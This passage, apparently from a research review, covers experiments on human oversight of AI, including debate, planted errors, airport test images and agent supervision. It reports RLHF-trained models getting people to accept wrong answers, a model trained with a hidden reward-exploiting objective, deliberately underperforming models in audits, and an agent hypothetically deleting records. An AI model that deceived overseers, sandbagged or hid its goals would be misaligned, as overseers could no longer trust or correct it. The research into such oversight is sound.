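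The tool gave no explanations, and the researchers think explanations could have helped or hurt. A display of the model's inputs might have revealed the fault, for instance by showing no previous referrals for a family the worker knew had several. But workers might also have mistaken the display for a complete summary and been less likely to open the records.

An experiment could settle this with the county's own data. Trained hotline workers would review past calls with the faulty scores that the tool displayed at the time, and for a random half of the calls they would also see the model's inputs. Their decisions would still have no real consequences, but the errors would be ones the tool had made in use, and any difference between the two halves would be the effect of showing the inputs.

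### Who takes part

Crowd workers are cheap and plentiful, which makes them good for detecting small effects and testing whether a display is confusing. They can't replace experts when catching an error takes knowledge of the subject. Experts are scarce, so researchers tend to have each one review more cases. The second fraud experiment covered 3,500 reviews by three analysts, which is plenty for learning how those three work but gives little basis for predicting what other analysts would do.

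The labels that studies give their participants can also mislead. Schlicker and colleagues call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. That sample suits a system for junior doctors better than one for cardiologists. In the innovation study, an "expert" was anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an employee, sponsor or reviewer.

Expertise made little difference in several of these studies. Experience didn't affect the results of the heart-sound trial, and professional analysts in the Shapley study were faster than other participants but not clearly more accurate. These results don't establish that crowd workers can stand in for professionals, because each study had few experts, and an experienced cardiologist who only hears a recording can't use most of what they have learned from practice, such as how to interpret a patient's appearance or previous examination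 findings.

### Participants who answer with chatbots

Researchers who recruit online also have to consider whether participants are doing the task themselves. Participants can paste a question or a screenshot into a chatbot and copy the answer, and software agents can fill in a whole questionnaire.

Participants' use of chatbots can bias the results as well as add noise. Suppose people reject 40% of wrong outputs on their own, with or without an explanation, and a chatbot rejects 90%. If 20% of the control group use a chatbot, the group rejects 50% of wrong outputs overall. Explanations give people more to read, so perhaps 30% of the explanation group use one, and that group rejects 55%. The explanation appears to help people catch errors, although it helped nobody. Random assignment doesn't prevent this bias, because participants turn to the chatbot after assignment.

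Ordinary attention checks won't catch chatbot-generated responses, because a chatbot processes every word. The checks may even favor such responses. In the student dropout experiment, most people missed the instruction hidden in an explanation, but a chatbot would probably have found it. Keeping only the responses that followed that instruction would exclude most of the human participants and keep the chatbots.

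Software that records pasting and switching between windows can detect some participants who consult a chatbot, but not those who use a second device. Supervised sessions, in a laboratory or at the participants' workplace, are more reliable. If professionals will be allowed to consult a chatbot at work, the experiment should allow it in every group and record what they ask.

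## Experiments on overseeing AI systems

Overseeing an AI is harder than taking its advice in a typical experiment. The system may be right 99 times in 100, so the overseer finds no error in nearly every check. The overseer may know less about the subject than the system does. Developers may have trained the system to give answers that people approve of, which can be wrong. The work is also long and dull, while most experiments end within an hour or two.

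### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on that output, and override or stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people normally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

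These rules don't apply yet. After a 2026 amendment, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Most of the technical standards companies could follow to show compliance are still unfinished.

Article 14 doesn't set the share of errors an overseer has to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from checklists to experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can show that a system has a stop button and that staff have been trained on over-reliance, but not whether they would notice when the system should be stopped.

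### People miss more when there is less to find

Psychologists have studied how people search images for rare targets, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a well-known experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports an experiment in which 14 radiologists at a US hospital agreed to have 100 old mammograms added to their normal workload over nine months. Half of the added mammograms showed cancer, but they were added so slowly that only about 1% of all the cases showed it. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in one laboratory session.

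| | In the clinic (about 1% cancer) | In the laboratory (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic, and all six laboratory readers found seven of them. Besides the difference in cancer rates, the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. But Evans and colleagues point out that people should, if anything, be more motivated when they think the patients are real.

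*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (*g* = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't change significantly. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that some studies finding small shifts went unpublished, so the true average shift is probably smaller than the pooled estimate.

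The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from this feedback that there was nothing to find. Researchers who provide it might therefore overestimate how often people miss targets in jobs where they seldom find out whether they were right.

### Experiments with too many errors

The target an overseer searches for is an error by the AI. In many of the advice experiments, the AI was wrong in a quarter or half of the cases. The visual search results suggest that people would miss a larger share of errors if errors were rare.

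Suppose that people follow 80% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones when half the outputs are wrong. Suppose also that when errors are rare, their threshold for following an output falls by 0.44 standard deviations, which is as far as the radiologists' threshold moved between the laboratory and the clinic. They would then follow 90% of right outputs and 34% of wrong ones, letting through a larger share of errors even though their discrimination (*d*′ = 1.68) is unchanged.

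A study in which the AI errs often can give a reasonable estimate of how well people tell correct outputs from wrong ones and still badly underestimate how many errors a real overseer will miss. It can also give misleading results about explanations, and no calculation can correct for this. Participants who expect every second output to be wrong have a reason to read each explanation, but an overseer who has just approved 200 correct outputs may have stopped reading them.

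Using a realistic error rate requires many reviews. If 1% of outputs are wrong, researchers need 10,000 reviews to get 100 judgements of wrong outputs. A design that needs fewer reviews per error gives each person 50 outputs, with a single error at a random place in the second half. If an explanation raises the share of people who catch the error from 40% to 54%, a study with about 195 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the increase. However, reviewing 50 outputs can't reproduce the boredom of doing the job for a year.

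### Test images at airports

Airports use threat image projection to measure screeners' vigilance without waiting for real threats. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or explosive to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener then learns that it was a test. Many countries require the system. Under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of the images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

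Threat image projection measures screeners' performance on the real job, among thousands of harmless bags, but the test images have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 test images from a European airport where screeners detected 88% of them. The raters judged that 34% of the images either had a visible flaw, such as a gun that passed through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scenario. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. Screeners at the airport may therefore have detected some of the test images by spotting the software's mistakes.

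The detection rate also says nothing about false alarms. A screener who stopped every passenger would score 100%.

Test images can change performance as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a target in 10% of the displays. Adding displays that always contained a T, followed by feedback, helped students find more of the real targets without raising false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the added displays contained it. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each mammogram.

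A bank could use the same method to test its loan officers. It would insert applications for which the AI's recommendation is known to be wrong, show explanations for a random half of them, and make sure that no decision on a test case took effect. It should also insert recommendations known to be correct, to measure false alarms. The errors should be copies of mistakes the AI has made, because officers might learn to recognise invented ones. Even then, the score would only measure how well officers catch kinds of error the bank already knows about, and frequent test cases would make them more alert than usual.

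Someone also has to collect the results. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some American airports had not been sending complete test-image results to the national database, which made the results less useful for improving training.

### Judges who can't read the source

Inserted test cases work when the organisers know the right answer and the overseer can find it. Researchers in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than the supervisor, want to know what happens when the overseer can't find the answer.

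One approach is debate, in which two experts, either people or AI systems, argue for different answers and a judge who knows less picks the winner. Researchers hope that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an opponent can expose it. To create a gap in knowledge, they often use questions about a long story that the debaters have read and the judge hasn't. The judge sees only the arguments and the passages the debaters quote. The researchers know the right answers, so they can score the judge.

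The usual control for a debate is a one-sided argument, called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues compared the two using human experts. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a one-sided argument. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. An earlier experiment with very short debates had found no benefit.

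The one-sided control is easy to beat partly because the researchers made the expert wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores only 50%. Most AI systems are right more often than that. If a system were right 90% of the time, a judge who accepted every answer would score higher than the judges in either debate experiment. A fairer control has the AI argue for the answer it would give if asked directly, and compares the judges with someone who always accepts that answer.

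Quotations probably account for much of the success too, because a real passage from the story is solid evidence, whoever chose it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. The judges were non-experts who chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft or "mirror life", before and after reading arguments by the AI model Claude Opus 4.5.

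| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One-sided argument | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (*p* = .028), and Carro and colleagues conclude that debate helps human judges while a one-sided argument doesn't. But the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. After reading, the two groups were nine points apart. Judging from the percentages, one group had about 92 judges and the other about 80, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. Judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time, when guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave better accuracy, which rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

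Overseeing AI systems may get harder as they improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Engels and colleagues of four oversight methods, each framed as a game between AI systems. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

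### Non-experts with an assistant

In another design, non-experts who know less than the AI about a subject answer questions with its help, and experts who know more than the AI supply the answer key. If the non-experts come close to the experts, the method might also work on questions where no expert exists. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than either the model alone or people without it.

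People can get that result, which looks like successful oversight, without checking any of the AI's answers. Suppose they know the answers to 40% of the questions, and the AI is right on 65% of the rest. Someone who answers what they know and copies the AI on everything else scores 40% + 0.65 × 60% = 79%, well above the AI.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data and found signs of this. On questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They may have asked more about harder questions, so the extra conversation may not have hurt, but it evidently didn't cause the improvement. The advantage should also shrink as models' knowledge comes to include everything the participants know.

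Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with 192 online participants, using questions that were hard for lay people and that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. A random half read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. This group did better than the other half when the model was wrong, but not overall. The two-sided arguments may mostly have made people more sceptical of the model. Because it gave three right answers for every wrong one, a loss of two points on the right answers is enough to cancel a gain of six on the wrong ones.

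In a second study, participants could research the model's answers online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, including the wrong ones. A hospital or bank that tells its overseers to "verify independently" may therefore make them more confident without helping them catch more errors.

### Answers that people like

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people approve of. If people can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, this training rewards both. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared models before and after such training. People had a few minutes to judge each answer to a reading or programming task. The training didn't make the models better at either task, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

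Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone. The untrained model serves as a control, and few studies of explanations have a comparable one. An experiment that uses only one version of a model can't show how its explanations will affect people after the model is trained further on their approval.

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, looked for the features that make explanations convincing. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams that answered each question, saw answers and explanations from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each one alone predicted whether the AI was right and whether the team chose the AI's answer.

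| Best predictors that the AI was right | Best predictors that people chose its answer |
|---|---|
| Shows understanding of the question (76%) | Contains quotations (70%) |
| Coherent reasoning (72%) | Similar in meaning to the question (66%) |
| | Shares words with the question (63%) |

Only one feature, how well an explanation cited evidence from the question, was among the six best predictors of both. A developer who trained a model to win these players' approval might get explanations that contain more quotations but no better reasoning.

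The evidence is correlational, and the two columns aren't quite comparable. A language model scored understanding and coherence, and it may have given higher marks to explanations whose answers it recognised as correct. Explanations also mattered little to the players, who cited one for only 4.4% of their answer changes. They mostly relied on whether the two AIs agreed. Researchers could test whether quotations cause misplaced trust by adding a quotation to a random half of the explanations without changing the reasoning.

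### The word "AI"

People may also respond to who seems to have produced an output. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this in a preregistered experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* and described in Parker's *Humans Monitoring AI* (2026). Education experts reviewed identical recommended grades for the same student work. Some believed the recommendations came from an AI, and others believed they came from a human grader.

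When a recommendation seemed too harsh, experts raised the grade more if they thought an AI had made it. Parker reports that a "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger with the AI label, but describes the gap in more than one way, so the figure is hard to interpret. The direction of the effect is clearer than its size, and it runs against the common worry that people defer to machines. Whether the students got fairer grades depends on what their work deserved.

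In experiments on explanations, every group should see the same source label. If one group reads a fluent, human-sounding explanation and the other sees only a score marked "AI", part of the difference in their results may come from whether people think they are correcting a human or an AI.

### Blind audits

In a blind audit, the organisers build a hidden flaw into a model and ask teams to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting known errors in the software that scored its answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internals or training data, did not.

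The audit task is close to what a real auditor does, and a team that names the flaw has clearly found it. But the teams knew that something was wrong, so they were at least partly forewarned, like the warned inspectors in the dog-breed study. Every team also had a faulty model, so the audit couldn't measure false alarms. Only one team lacked full access, so its failure might have had another cause.

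The UK AI Security Institute accounted for false alarms in an exercise published in December 2025. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Some methods that exposed the underperforming models also raised suspicion about the others, a problem that an audit with only underperforming models would not have revealed.

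To test explanations this way, organisers would give them to a random half of the auditors. Four teams are far too few for that comparison. Researchers would learn more about the explanations from fifty individual auditors who each examine several small models, some of them without flaws, though they would learn less about how a skilled team works.

### Agents that work for hours

An AI agent may edit files, run programs and search the web for hours before anyone looks at the result. Developers often let agents work alone for less time than this, partly because human attention is limited. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

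How often an overseer encounters errors depends on what they review. If each step has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, a run of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. An overseer who approves every step will almost never see an error and will probably stop looking for them. If they review finished runs instead, they will encounter errors often but have to find each one among 1,000 steps.

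Planted errors also work well in studies of how people oversee AI systems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise a coding agent on six short tasks. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

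In another third of the tasks, the checks failed visibly. People caught half of the silent defects that came right after such a failure, but only 1 in 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If it is reliable, a visible failure makes people vigilant for only a few minutes, which wouldn't help in a run that lasts all afternoon. Two thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, so people who rarely see an error might catch even fewer defects.

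*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies that varied what a computer-operating agent told people about its work. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

Researchers can't replace planted errors with a log of the errors people happen to catch. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a scientist worked with a team of agents on three real experiments. Cases where the scientist caught an agent's error made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. These figures show how the team divided the work of correction, but not how good the scientist was at catching errors, because nobody knows how many errors everyone missed.

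Other designs need some adapting. Organisers could insert a recorded run with a known flaw into an overseer's queue, as airports do with bags, as long as it can't affect anything real. A blind audit could use the complete log of a long run. Debate might suit agents surprisingly well, because the log can replace the hidden story. Two AI systems would argue over whether the agent followed its instructions, and the judge would see only the lines they quote. When a task has no single right answer, researchers can also randomise which answer an agent favours, as in the farming trial.

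The standard advice experiment, in which people accept or reject one output at a time, carries over least well to overseeing agents because it does not measure when the overseer notices an error. Suppose an agent starts deleting customer records 40 minutes into a three-hour run. One overseer stops it five minutes later, and another notices only at the end of the run. Both caught the error, but the second let the deletions continue for more than two hours. Experiments with agents should therefore record how long detection took and how much damage was left to repair.

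Researchers should also record how much work people had to review to get the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make the final results 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.
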